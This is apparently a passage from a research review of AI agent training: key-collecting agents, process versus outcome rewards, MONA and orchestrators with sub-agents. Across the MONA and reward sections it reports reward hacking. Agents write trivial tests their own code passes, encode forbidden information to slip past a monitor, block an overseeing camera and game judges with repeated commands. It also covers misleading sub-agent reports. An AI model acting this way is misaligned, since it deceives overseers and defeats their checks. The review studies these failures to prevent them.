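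In practice, a program searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them. The experiments included a version of Keys and Chests with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones. Agents trained on randomly sampled mazes generalised badly until about 10% of the mazes were distinguishing. In a simpler task, where a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

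The most advanced method in the study, ACCEL, keeps a store of high-regret mazes and adds edited copies of them. Using exact regret, it trained agents that generalised well at every positive share of distinguishing mazes tested, down to 1 in 100,000. But calculating exact regret required an algorithm that solved each maze, and designers won't have an equivalent for most real tasks.

Without such an algorithm, the program has to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own best attempt. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse on Keys and Chests than random sampling. Suppose, for example, that the agent has never opened more than one of a maze's three chests and now opens one every time. The estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, but the true regret is 2 chests. The program therefore drops the maze, although the agent badly needs practice on it.

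The method also needs some distinguishing mazes to start from, or edits that can create them. The edits in the main experiments couldn't create them, so none of the methods could help when training contained no such mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the unusual levels. If a reward model had learned to reward key collection, more practice with surplus keys would make the agent collect more of them.

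### A language model and a useless key

A language model given a maze already has associations from its training. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. In some grids, it needed a key to open a door on the way. Others had a key but no door. Another set had two equally short paths with a useless key on one of them, and a matching set had the same paths without the key. They did about 100 runs of each kind.

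| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two paths, key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Two paths, no key | 75.5% | no key present |

The model could use a subgoal when it needed one. When the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. However, only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal. In an open grid, a random move also brings the agent closer to a given square about half the time, so the baseline for the 75% figure is nearer 50% than 0%.

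On the grids with two paths, the difference in success is 4.1 percentage points, or about four runs. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error is about 6 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The share of optimal moves was slightly higher with the key (76.0%) than without it (74.3%). The evidence that the key made the model more likely to take its path is stronger than the evidence that the key did harm. The model picked up the key 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it chose between the paths at random, though it might have taken that path more often even without the key.

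Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal doesn't always override this association. In the maze experiment, by contrast, the agent learned about keys from the reward for opening chests. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained the symbols for keys and doors. Replacing the key with an unfamiliar object would help separate these explanations.

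A test of one small model can show that an agent may handle a necessary subgoal perfectly and still pursue a useless one, but not how common this is or whether stronger models do it less. A larger model might be better at ignoring the key, or it might have stronger associations with keys. Testing this also requires tasks that the model can otherwise do. Arghal and colleagues observed that even frontier models retraced their steps unnecessarily in grids they could see only in part, so a detour towards a key in such a grid could simply be bad navigation.

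### Would a real subgoal limit itself?

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that wanting something as a means is safer than these results might suggest. They imagine someone who wants only to bake a chocolate cake and has no cocoa. This person doesn't mind if the oven melts after the cake is done, but does mind if getting the cocoa leaves them with a melted oven or broken eggs before they can bake. The subgoal of getting cocoa is therefore limited by the need to preserve everything else the cake requires.

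The limits are broader in a restaurant. A chef who bakes a cake for the sake of the restaurant doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so the chef avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools, and puts the eggs back where the other chefs will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles corrigibility, which means that an AI system doesn't resist correction or obstruct the people in charge of it. They suggest building an agent whose goals are all of this kind, with no terminal goal.

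Their argument specifies what Yudkowsky's parent-goal context would contain. On this account, the key collector in the maze didn't have an instrumental goal, because an agent that wanted keys only to open chests would stop collecting them once it had enough.

One commenter on the post objected that the chefs cooperate because they share a goal, and that an agent has no obvious reason to protect the plans of people with different goals. The commenter's example was that chefs don't run a kitchen for the benefit of its cockroaches. Another pointed out that serving the larger goal sometimes means wrecking other subgoals, as when a restaurant closes for renovation and leaves its chefs temporarily out of work. Others doubted that fixed limits would work without a higher goal to check them against, since strict limits might paralyse the agent and it might find a way round loose ones. Someone replied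 that the limits needn't be rigid and should reflect whatever most plans have in common.

These objections mostly concern the proposal to do without a terminal goal. The more modest claim, that a subgoal should inherit limits from the plan it belongs to, seems right, but it describes an agent that plans well, and training may not produce one. Wentworth and Lorell report no experiments, but they propose training a system to work with copies of itself, or with other systems, on a range of larger goals and seeing what it learns.

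If a trained agent stops at three keys when there are three chests, that is some evidence that it has subgoals of this kind, but an agent trained with surplus keys might have learned to stop as a separate rule. Stronger evidence would be the agent respecting a limit that had never mattered in training. Suppose it had always had plenty of fuel, and now fetching a distant key would leave it too little to reach the chest. An agent that pursues the key only as a means should leave it, though the experimenter would first have to check that the agent has learned how fuel works. Another test would be to open the chests while the agent is on its way to a key and see whether it turns back.

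The existing experiments don't go this far. Langosco and colleagues' agent failed even the simplest version, by collecting keys it couldn't use. GPT-OSS-20B left the useless key alone in 83% of runs, which is consistent with a model that pursues keys only as a means, but also with one that heads for the square named in its prompt and is sometimes diverted.

### Can behaviour identify a goal?

All these experiments infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, but different goals can produce the same behaviour. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else can turn it on. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press the button will both press it as often as they can. The reward arrives ten seconds after the press, which shows that it is for the lamp turning on. But training selects agents by their behaviour,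 which is identical here.

If an agent keeps pressing a button that lights a lamp, an experimenter can disconnect the lamp to test whether the agent wants the light. If the agent stops pressing, it probably wanted the light. If it continues, it may want to press the button, or it may not have understood that the button no longer works. A test of what an agent wants therefore also depends on what it believes. Arghal and colleagues note that behaviour can in principle identify a goal if the agent pursues it perfectly and generalises perfectly to environments that the experimenter designs, but they doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions.

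We can often predict what an agent will do without identifying its goal completely. If we know that it behaves as if it wanted surplus keys, we can predict that it will waste time on them. Langosco and colleagues accordingly claim only that a plausible substitute goal explains what their agents did. They also propose a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed, which compares how well it fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a policy that isn't pursuing one. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a run heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a run that got lost. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it needs prior assumptions about which goals are likely.

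Inspecting an agent's value estimates does not always reveal the goal it pursues. In the platform game, the critic, the network that estimates value, gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, which suggests that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. The critic and the network that chose the moves had learned different substitutes for the coin.

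Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so many apparent lapses may come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a different goal. This is only a correlation, because the researchers could change the model's moves only by altering its internal activity in every layer at once. They also trained the probes on grids without keys, so explaining the detours towards a useless key would require a similar study of whether the model still represents a door that isn't there.

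## Step-by-step rewards for language-model agents, 2022–2026

Agents can develop subgoals that nobody rewarded. Designers of language-model agents have also gone back to rewarding subgoals on purpose, because their agents now take dozens of steps before anyone can judge the result. An agent might read files, run commands and look at images for an hour before it produces a program or an edited video. An outcome reward gives the final result one score, while a process reward scores individual steps.

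### One score for fifty steps

Several of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method in which a model attempts the same task several times. If attempt *i* gets an outcome score of *o*ᵢ, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{o_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Every step of the attempt gets the same advantage. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, makes 10 mistakes and still does better than in its other attempts. Training then makes all 50 steps more likely, mistakes included. Helpful steps turn up more often in successful attempts, so these errors partly cancel over time, but that may take a great many attempts.

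Early evidence for scoring steps came from mathematics. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and others found that models trained with feedback on each step of school-level problems got about as many answers right as models trained with feedback on the answer alone, but reached fewer of them through faulty reasoning. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and others at OpenAI had people label the steps in solutions to competition problems. A reward model trained on the labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers.

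Human labels of this kind are expensive, so later researchers replaced them with automatic estimates of how often a model goes on to succeed from a given step. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reported in *Rewarding Progress* that reward models trained this way had improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%.

The Chinese company DeepSeek abandoned process reward models for its reasoning model R1, and its 2025 paper gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned process reward makes reward hacking likely, and retraining the reward model to prevent it takes more computation. DeepSeek still thought such models were useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search.

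R1 mostly learned from problems whose answers a program could check. The argument for process rewards looked stronger for agents that use tools, because their tasks are longer and often have no single right answer.

### An agent that edits film trailers

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested process rewards on trailer editing. They built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 716 of them. The other 81 tasks came from six films that the model hadn't seen in training. There were four types of task:

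- Content Selection: choose which shots to use;
- Narrative Sequencing: put shuffled shots in order;
- Rough Cut: decide where each shot starts and ends;
- Fine Cut: add dialogue, music and transitions, and render the result.

Fine Cut is by far the longest. The untrained model took 87 turns on it, compared with 15 to 22 on the others. A turn is one response from the model and may contain several tool calls.

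The outcome score for the first two types came from a comparison with the real trailer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, helped to grade the other two. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged individual turns, giving +1 for new relevant information, a verified correction or an edit that advanced the task, 0 for routine work, and −1 for a clear error. Each turn's process score was the average of up to three judgements.

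The training signal for turn *t* of attempt *i* was

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

The first term is the outcome advantage. The second compares the turn's process score with those of the other attempts at the same turn number, and λ sets its weight. Zhao and colleagues trained the model for 50 updates under each of three settings: the outcome reward alone, λ fixed at 0.5, and λ falling from 0.5 to zero.

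| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Decaying process weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

(The figure of 0.46 follows from the overall average and the other three scores in that row.)

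With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The finished agent seemed diligent, viewing more images than the agent trained on outcomes alone, reasoning at greater length and more often writing that it was correcting itself. It also made 166 tool calls per task instead of 52. In 44.1% of its runs it hit a limit on turns or text before finishing, compared with 0.3% for outcome-only training. On Content Selection it did worse than the untrained model and about as well as an agent that selects every shot (0.478).

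A run that delivers nothing scores zero, so unfinished runs could account for the whole drop. If every run that hit a limit scored zero, the others averaged about 0.60. Zhao and colleagues suggest that inspecting and reflecting helped at first, but that further training led the model to overuse them until it ran out of budget.

A more specific cause may be the judge's scoring rules, though the experiment doesn't test this. A plain message that ends the task counts as a status update and scores 0, while one more useful look at a clip scores 1. If eight attempts reach turn 30, and seven inspect another clip while one finishes, the mean process score is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.354. The finishing turn therefore gets a process advantage of −2.47, or −1.24 after multiplying by λ. Training then makes the agent less likely to finish at that point unless that attempt's outcome advantage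 is above 1.24.

Fine Cut was the exception: even the fixed weight raised its score, from 0.201 with outcome reward alone to 0.239. Zhao and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In the untrained model's runs, the judge rated 17% of Fine Cut turns good and 36% bad, while on the other tasks good turns far outnumbered bad ones. A single score for the whole run is least informative when the run contains such a mixture. The untrained model was also close to the limit of 100 turns on Fine Cut, so process rewards had little room to make its runs longer. On the three shorter types, the fixed weight roughly doubled or more than doubled the number of turns compared with outcome-only training.

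Zhao and colleagues also tried a still finer signal. They gave a copy of the original model extra information and trained the agent to match the copy's predictions word by word. When the copy was given reference answers, the overall score was 0.277, about the same as with no training. When it was given suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044. Word-by-word feedback evidently did not help unless it was based on good information.

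Each method had only one training run, and each task type had 14 to 26 test tasks, so small gaps in the table, such as 0.821 against 0.804, mean little. The change in the number of unfinished runs is far too large to dismiss that way, although another training run might have gone wrong earlier, later or not at all.

### Reducing the process reward over time

In the best-scoring version, λ stayed at 0.5 for the first 20 updates and then followed

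$$\lambda(u) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

until it reached zero at update 30. It fell quickly, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. The last 20 updates used only the outcome reward.

Only 6.2% of this agent's runs hit a limit, yet it kept many of the behaviors the judge had encouraged. It viewed 130 images per task, compared with 84 after outcome-only training. The process reward seems to have worked as a temporary aid to exploration, much as random goals did for the four-legged robots.

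But Zhao and colleagues chose the interval after seeing the results with the fixed weight. A designer copying the method needs a reliable outcome score, and probably one failed run, to find out when the process reward stops helping. That point may also differ between tasks. Fine Cut might have gained from a longer period of process rewards, and Content Selection might have done better without them.

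Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, let the agent's own accuracy set the schedule. Their agents answer questions by searching several sources, and a common failure is to call a search tool and then ignore what it returns. The reward for an answer mixes two scores, one for whether the cited evidence supports the answer and one for whether the answer is correct. The weight on support is

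$$\alpha = \sigma\bigl(\kappa(\tau - \bar c)\bigr)$$

where σ is now the logistic function, *c̄* is a running average of correctness, τ is a threshold and κ sets how sharply the weight changes. With τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, for example, the weight on support is 0.88 when the agent gets 30% of answers right and 0.12 when it gets 70% right. In their ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a method), an unchanging equal mix learned more slowly and ended lower.

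This rule adapts to the task, but it could worsen the kind of failure seen in the trailer study. If over-optimising a process reward lowers accuracy, the formula raises that reward's weight again.

The agent in *Proof-of-Use* also earns rewards for individual steps, and these keep their full weight throughout. One of them uses a small intervention test. After the agent says that a document is helpful, the program replaces it with irrelevant text and measures how far the agent's confidence in that verdict drops. If it drops from 0.9 to 0.2, the reward is 0.7. An agent that calls every document helpful without reading it earns nothing. A drop shows that the verdict depends on the document, but the final answer may still not depend on it.

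### Paying for steps only when the result is right

Another approach makes the process reward conditional on success. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a model to judge which of two long answers is better, using search tools to check the facts. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \operatorname{sign}(R_{\text{outcome}})\,\lambda R_{\text{tool}}$$

*R*outcome is positive if the model picks the better answer. The sign term is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, so the model gets credit for choosing suitable tools only when its verdict is correct.

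If a correct verdict earns 1 and the tool score lies between 0 and 1, we can work out how much accuracy this reward could sacrifice. Let *p*\* be the best achievable rate of correct verdicts. A policy with that rate earns at least *p*\*, while a policy with a rate of *p* earns at most *p*(1 + λ). The policy with the highest reward must therefore satisfy

$$p \ge \frac{p^*}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.5 and a best achievable accuracy of 90%, an agent trained to the optimum could be correct only 60% of the time if that let it collect far more tool credit. With a plain sum of the two rewards, accuracy could fall to 40%, so the condition limits decoupling but does not rule it out.

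It also removes the process reward where that reward might be most useful. An agent that always fails a task gets no credit for good early steps, so it learns nothing from them. A correct result also doesn't prove that the steps contributed. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, and with each correct guess it also earns credit for any suitable tools it called.

Hu and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter judge reached 91% accuracy on three test sets similar to its training data. A rival judge with no tools reached 68% after further training on the same data. The two judges differ in more than the reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reward's condition contributed.

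### Penalising errors without paying for good steps

A third repair gives no positive reward for any step. Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*, trained agents for simulated household tasks and science experiments, in which a single language model proposes subgoals and carries them out. Simple rules subtract points when the agent:

- names an object that isn't in the room;
- ends a subgoal on a failed action, in a run that later succeeds;
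- repeats an action under the same subgoal and gets the same response;
- breaks the required output format.

The score for a step is the outcome reward plus these penalties. A step with no errors gets the full outcome reward, and extra activity can't raise the score above that, so an agent like the trailer editor would gain nothing by inspecting one more clip.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with and without the penalties, for two sizes of model.

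| Model | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, with penalties | 96.1 | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| 3 billion parameters, without | 90.3 | 57.9 | 57.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, with penalties | 99.2 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, without | 91.4 | 62.8 | 69.2 |

The penalties helped in all six comparisons, and they also cut the smaller model's average number of steps on ALFWorld from 20.7 to 16.5. The subgoals mattered more than the penalties. When Diao and colleagues removed the subgoals, along with the summaries of finished subgoals that keep the agent's working text short, the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld fell to 73.9%.

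Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, combine a more generous reward with penalties for gaming it. Their agents fix software and work in a computer terminal. Each run follows a plan with several stages, and the agent earns +1 for each stage whose conditions it meets and −1 for each stage whose conditions it doesn't. Programs check some of the conditions and a language model judges the rest. The agent can fool the judge, for example by running the same test command several times to satisfy a condition that asks for repeated attempts at a fix. A lower level of checks therefore gives −1 to steps that match known tricks, including repeated and empty commands, and 0 to all other steps.

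They tested the penalties at this level by repeating a short training run without them. The agent trained with the penalties solved 56.0% of SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 49.4% for the agent trained without them. The agent trained without penalties also issued 67% more repeated commands than the untrained model, while the one trained with them issued almost none.

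The stage rewards adjust an outcome reward of 1 for a successful run or −1 for a failed one. Each stage adds or subtracts 0.5 in a successful run but only 0.2 in a failed one. A stage therefore scores 1.5 or 0.5 in a successful run and −0.8 or −1.2 in a failed one, so unless a penalty applies, no step in a failed run can outscore a step in a successful one. Training uses both kinds of process reward only when none of the attempts at a problem succeed or at least 75% do. Otherwise it uses outcome rewards alone, because the outcomes differ enough to learn from.

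Penalties can only cover errors that somebody has thought of, so an agent that learns not to repeat a command could alternate between two useless ones instead. Repeated commands almost disappeared, but this was measured by the same checks that penalised them, so the result can't show whether the agent found a trick that wasn't on the list. A rule can also forbid something useful, such as checking the same folder three times while waiting for a download.

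### Rewarding a better chance of success

Setlur and colleagues give a step a positive reward only if it makes progress, meaning that it increases the probability of reaching a correct answer. An agent therefore gets no reward for merely restating the question. A step that makes a wrong statement can still be rewarded if it leads the model towards the right answer.

A process reward can score each step by how much it changes the probability of reaching a correct solution. To measure this probability, a second model, called the prover, tries to finish the solution from before and after the step. If the prover is the same as the model in training, the process reward adds nothing, because GRPO and similar methods already compare steps by how often they lead that model to succeed. The prover also can't distinguish good steps from bad ones if it is so weak that it fails from any step, or so strong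 that it succeeds from any step.

One way to get a stronger prover is to give the original model *K* attempts and keep the best. If it succeeds with probability *p* in one attempt, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For example, one attempt might succeed 10% of the time after a good step and 2% after a bad one.

| Attempts (*K*) | Success after good step | Success after bad step | Difference |
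|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| 20 | 88% | 33% | 55 points |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A moderately better prover makes differences between steps much easier to see. Setlur and colleagues also found that a prover weaker than the model in training can help the model if the prover distinguishes between steps and its judgements broadly agree with the model's own chances of success.

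The method was tested on mathematics problems, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Adding progress rewards during training raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards alone, and the models needed a fifth to a sixth as many training samples. Earlier automatic process rewards had produced much smaller gains.

Progress rewards resemble potential-based shaping, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. But Setlur and colleagues credit a step only with its own change and leave out the later changes, which would otherwise cancel against it. The score for step *a* in state *s* is

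$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where the first term is the trained model's own chance of success after the step, the second is the change in the prover's chance, and α is a weight. The step gets its feedback sooner, but the shaping theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

Suppose one step raises the prover's chance of success from 30% to 60% but lowers the trained model's from 50% to 40%, perhaps because it sets up a method that only the prover can use. Another step changes neither chance. The first step scores 0.4 + 0.3α and the second scores 0.5, so training favours the harmful step when α is above 1/3.

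Running the prover from every step would be too slow, so in practice a trained network predicts the change, and the agent can exploit any errors the network makes. The method also needs tasks whose answers a program can check many thousands of times, which is easy in mathematics but very expensive for a rendered trailer.

### Is the final result enough?

Some researchers, including two groups cited by Zhao and colleagues, think explicit process rewards are unnecessary even for long tasks. Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller argued in 2025 that GRPO with an outcome reward already contains a hidden process reward. If four attempts begin with the same step and three succeed, the three successes reinforce that step and the one failure penalizes it, which amounts to an estimate of the step's value. In 2026, Pu and others argued that outcome rewards can suffice for long tasks if the agent explores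 widely enough.

The trailer study supports them on its three shorter types of task, where outcome-only training averaged 0.559 and training with a decaying process weight averaged 0.568. On Fine Cut, process rewards did help. *Lean4AgenticRL* also provides evidence against relying on outcomes alone. In a 30-update comparison on software problems, an agent trained with outcome rewards improved for 15 updates but fell back to about its starting level by update 20, while the agent with all three levels of reward kept improving. This is one comparison with one small model, and wider exploration might have prevented the first agent's decline.

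A different objection is that a model can reach a correct result by bad methods. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking in large models that checking only the final answer encourages models to guess, invent their reasoning or misuse tools. More training on the same outcome wouldn't reveal these faults, because the outcome score is already high.

The right balance between process and outcome rewards therefore depends on how far one trusts the measure of the outcome. If a program can verify the result and the agent can't interfere with the check, a process reward mainly speeds up learning, and fading it out makes sense. But if the agent can influence the evidence used to score it, returning to the outcome reward would strengthen its incentive to do so.

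### Approved steps and short-sighted training

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for relying on approved steps. It addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by carrying out a plan the designer would not want. No single step in the plan would have earned that reward alone. A designer who notices such a plan can change the reward, but future agents may find plans that nobody recognises as bad.

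MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops all later rewards from what the agent maximises. Each action is chosen only for

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where *r*^I is the immediate reward and *r*^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

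In one of the MONA test environments, a language model first writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code that must pass them. The reward for the first step depends on whether the tests are valid and correct, but not on how well they cover the problem. Suppose any valid set of tests earns 1, and the code earns 1 on trivial tests but 0.6 on thorough ones. An ordinary agent earns 2 in total with trivial tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so it learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for the code does not affect how the agent learns to write tests. If the overseer gives 0.5 for thorough tests and 0 for trivial ones, the agent learns to write thorough tests.

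In the experiment, the ordinary agent learned to write tests that its own code could easily pass, and its training reward rose. The MONA agent earned a lower training reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues repeated both kinds of training ten times.

The MONA paper describes two other environments. In one, a model summarises a loan application and then decides on it. Using the applicant's nationality improves the score, but a monitor checks for this, and the ordinary agent learns to pass the nationality from the summary to the decision in encoded form. In the other, a simple agent in a grid world earns a reward for moving a block to a target while a camera watches. The ordinary agent blocks the camera first and then collects the reward twice. MONA prevented the hack in all three environments.

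A theorem explains why. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence the reward and approval for that action but, unlike an ordinary agent, no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The theorem covers only the incentives that training creates, so a model might still carry out a multi-step hack because of something it learned elsewhere.

In MONA, the overseer's approval must not depend on what happens after the action. If it does, later results again affect the training of earlier steps, and Farquhar and colleagues show that multi-step hacking can return. This rule seems to exclude Setlur and colleagues' progress reward, which comes from finishing solutions and checking the answers. Setlur and colleagues treat later success as the best sign that a step was good, while MONA leaves it out because the agent might have arranged it.

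Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA agents may miss good strategies that people don't understand. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a MONA agent would have had no reason to learn it. The researchers present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for today's, where they consider the risks still limited.

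MONA also leaves single steps open to reward hacking. An agent can learn to flatter the overseer, or to make an action look more useful than it is. The trailer editor shows how this could ruin a long task even without a plan. Its process reward for each turn depended only on the judge's opinion of that turn, much like approval in MONA. Each further look at a clip could seem worthwhile by itself, but together they used up the budget. The comparison is inexact because the trailer agent also had an outcome reward and its judge wasn't estimating future prospects. An overseer who counted the remaining turns might have stopped approving inspections in time.

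The evidence for MONA comes from environments designed to contain a particular hack. The two that use language models last only two steps and use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model. A fairer test of the dispute would train agents on tasks of sixty turns or more, with an outcome score that they can tamper with and a second score that they can't. It would use the second score to compare MONA with a decaying process reward.

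## Orchestrators and their sub-agents, 2023–2026

In many language-model systems, an orchestrator, itself a language model, now splits a long task among sub-agents and combines their results. In early frameworks such as AutoGen and ChatDev, both from 2023, a programmer usually fixed the agents' roles in advance. In newer systems, the orchestrator decides during the task how many sub-agents to create and what each should do. Like Dayan and Hinton's manager, it sets subgoals for the agents below it, but it writes them in sentences.

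### From instruction to report

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, describe a new sub-agent by four things that the orchestrator chooses:

$$\phi_i = (r_i, m_i, \tau_i, c_i)$$

Here *r* is the sub-agent's role, *m* is the language model that plays it, τ is the set of tools it may use, and *c* is the text of the subtask plus any context the orchestrator includes. The sub-agent works from these and sends back a report. The orchestrator writes the final answer from the reports.

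Suppose a hospital wants the cheapest supplier that can deliver 500 boxes of gloves by Friday. The orchestrator sends a sub-agent to each of ten suppliers with the instruction "find the lowest price per box". This instruction omits the deadline and the quantity, so one sub-agent may follow it and recommend gloves that arrive in a month, while another may quote a price that applies only to orders of 10,000 boxes. If a supplier's page won't load, a third may report a price from an old catalogue as current.

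The managers in Dayan and Hinton's feudal system also kept their workers ignorant of the larger task, but by design. An orchestrator could easily mention the Friday deadline, and a sub-agent that understands language can ask whether there is a deadline or guess that there is one.

False reports are harder to deal with. If each of the ten reports independently has a 95% chance of being accurate, there is only about a 60% chance that all ten are. The orchestrator then picks the lowest price, which favours reports that understate the price. It could check the sub-agents' work, but reading all of it would take much of the effort that delegation saves.

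*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents worked in sequence. Later agents didn't check whether earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the chain still produced a confident probability. In another case, the agents criticised one another's forecasts, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

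### The reward for Kimi K2.5

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to work as an orchestrator. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives the reward for a solution *y* to a task *x* as

$$r(x,y) = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents that work at the same time, the second rewards it for the proportion of subtasks the sub-agents finish, and the last scores the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the first two terms count.

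The parallel term addresses what the report calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. Early in training, the orchestrator probably splits tasks badly, so it scores better working alone. Training only on results could then make it stop delegating before it learns to delegate well.

With this term, however, the orchestrator can earn reward by creating sub-agents it doesn't need. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and added the finish term to prevent it, since a sub-agent without a workable subtask has nothing to finish. But trivial subtasks are the easiest to finish, so the finish term gives the orchestrator an incentive to set them.

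The table illustrates this with invented scores. The last three columns give the total reward for different weights.

| Plan | Result | Parallel | Finished | λ₁ = 0.5, λ₂ = 0 | Both 0.5 | Both 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Split the task usefully | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 0.70 |
| Create many idle sub-agents | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
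| Set many trivial subtasks | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

With the parallel term alone, idle sub-agents receive more reward than a useful split. Adding the finish term reverses that, but trivial subtasks then receive the most. The useful split receives the most when both weights are zero, or when they are equal and below about 0.29.

Moonshot gradually reduces both weights to zero during training, much like the decaying process reward for the trailer editor, so that the final orchestrator optimises only the result. This removes the incentive to set trivial subtasks, but the orchestrator may keep setting them. Training compares several attempts at the same task, so if every attempt uses trivial subtasks, the comparison can't show that a useful split would do better.

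Moonshot also limits the orchestrator's "critical steps", which count only the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t}\Bigl(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Bigr)$$

Suppose a search takes 30 steps. If three sub-agents take 10 steps each, the search takes 11 critical steps, including one for the orchestrator to create them. If one sub-agent takes 28 steps and the other two take 1 each, the total is 29, only one fewer than without sub-agents. Adding twenty sub-agents that take one step each wouldn't change either total. The limit therefore encourages a balanced split but doesn't discourage needless sub-agents that finish quickly.

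Only the orchestrator learns during this training. The sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, so the orchestrator's experience with them doesn't go out of date as it would if they kept improving. Freezing them also removes the need to decide which sub-agent deserves credit for the final result. The drawback is that a frozen sub-agent can't learn to serve the larger task better, though it also can't learn to get the orchestrator's approval with misleading reports.

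### What outsiders can check

Moonshot compared the trained orchestrator and its sub-agents with a single Kimi K2.5 agent on three sets of tasks.

| Test | Single agent | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard research questions) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's in-house test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The sub-agents also made WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster. But much of the BrowseComp gain may come from keeping each agent's working text short. A single agent that discarded its history when necessary scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the version with sub-agents.

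Moonshot released the finished model, so outsiders can run it. To repeat the training, they would also need the specially written training tasks and the earlier versions of the model that served as sub-agents. Moonshot describes the reward but doesn't give the values of its weights or the schedule for reducing them. The largest relative gain is on a test that Moonshot developed internally. These comparisons also don't show how much the reward's parallel and finish terms contributed. Measuring that would require training orchestrators without them.

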